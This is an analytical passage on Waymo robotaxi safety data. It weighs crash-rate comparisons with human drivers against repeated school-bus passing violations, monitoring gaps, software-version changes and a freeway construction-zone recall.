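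An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). An overall average therefore depends on where the cars drive and might not hold in a new city.

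The crash rate is consistent with the school bus violations. Waymo's recall report says that none of the violations it covers led to a collision, so they didn't add to the crash count. For the same reason, test accuracy did not reveal violations of property 2.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that passing a school bus is harmless. If 19 independent violations all end without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is still about 15% per violation.

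Averages per mile can make such a rule look less important than it is. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, the 24 violations known in January come to about one per 900,000 miles. But the rule applies only when a car meets a stopped school bus, and there are no public figures on how often that happens. To measure the violation rate, someone would have to count the encounters in which the car waited as well as those in which it didn't.

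Counts of violations on the road also depend on monitoring. The bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras that record passing vehicles. In a district without them, the same behaviour could easily go unrecorded, so a lower count might only reflect fewer cameras.

Waymo's cars could break the rule less often than people do and still break it, so a comparison with human drivers does not show whether the cars obey it. Human drivers do break the rule. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12, and Waymo considered human violation rates before it decided on the recall. A fleet can also repeat a fault more persistently than an individual driver repeats a mistake, because every car with the same software has the fault until the company fixes it. Pickford, of the Austin school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket,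 whereas the Waymo cars kept committing violations.

Construction zones are another such case besides school buses. According to NHTSA, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in 2026 because their software could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. When the agency described the recall, Waymo had restricted freeway driving but was still developing a permanent remedy. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California regulators took the cars off the state's freeways in November after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

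Past miles are also less informative after the software changes. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The software that introduced the school bus fault came out the following month, so all those miles were driven with earlier versions. The first known violation came within weeks of the new version's wide release.
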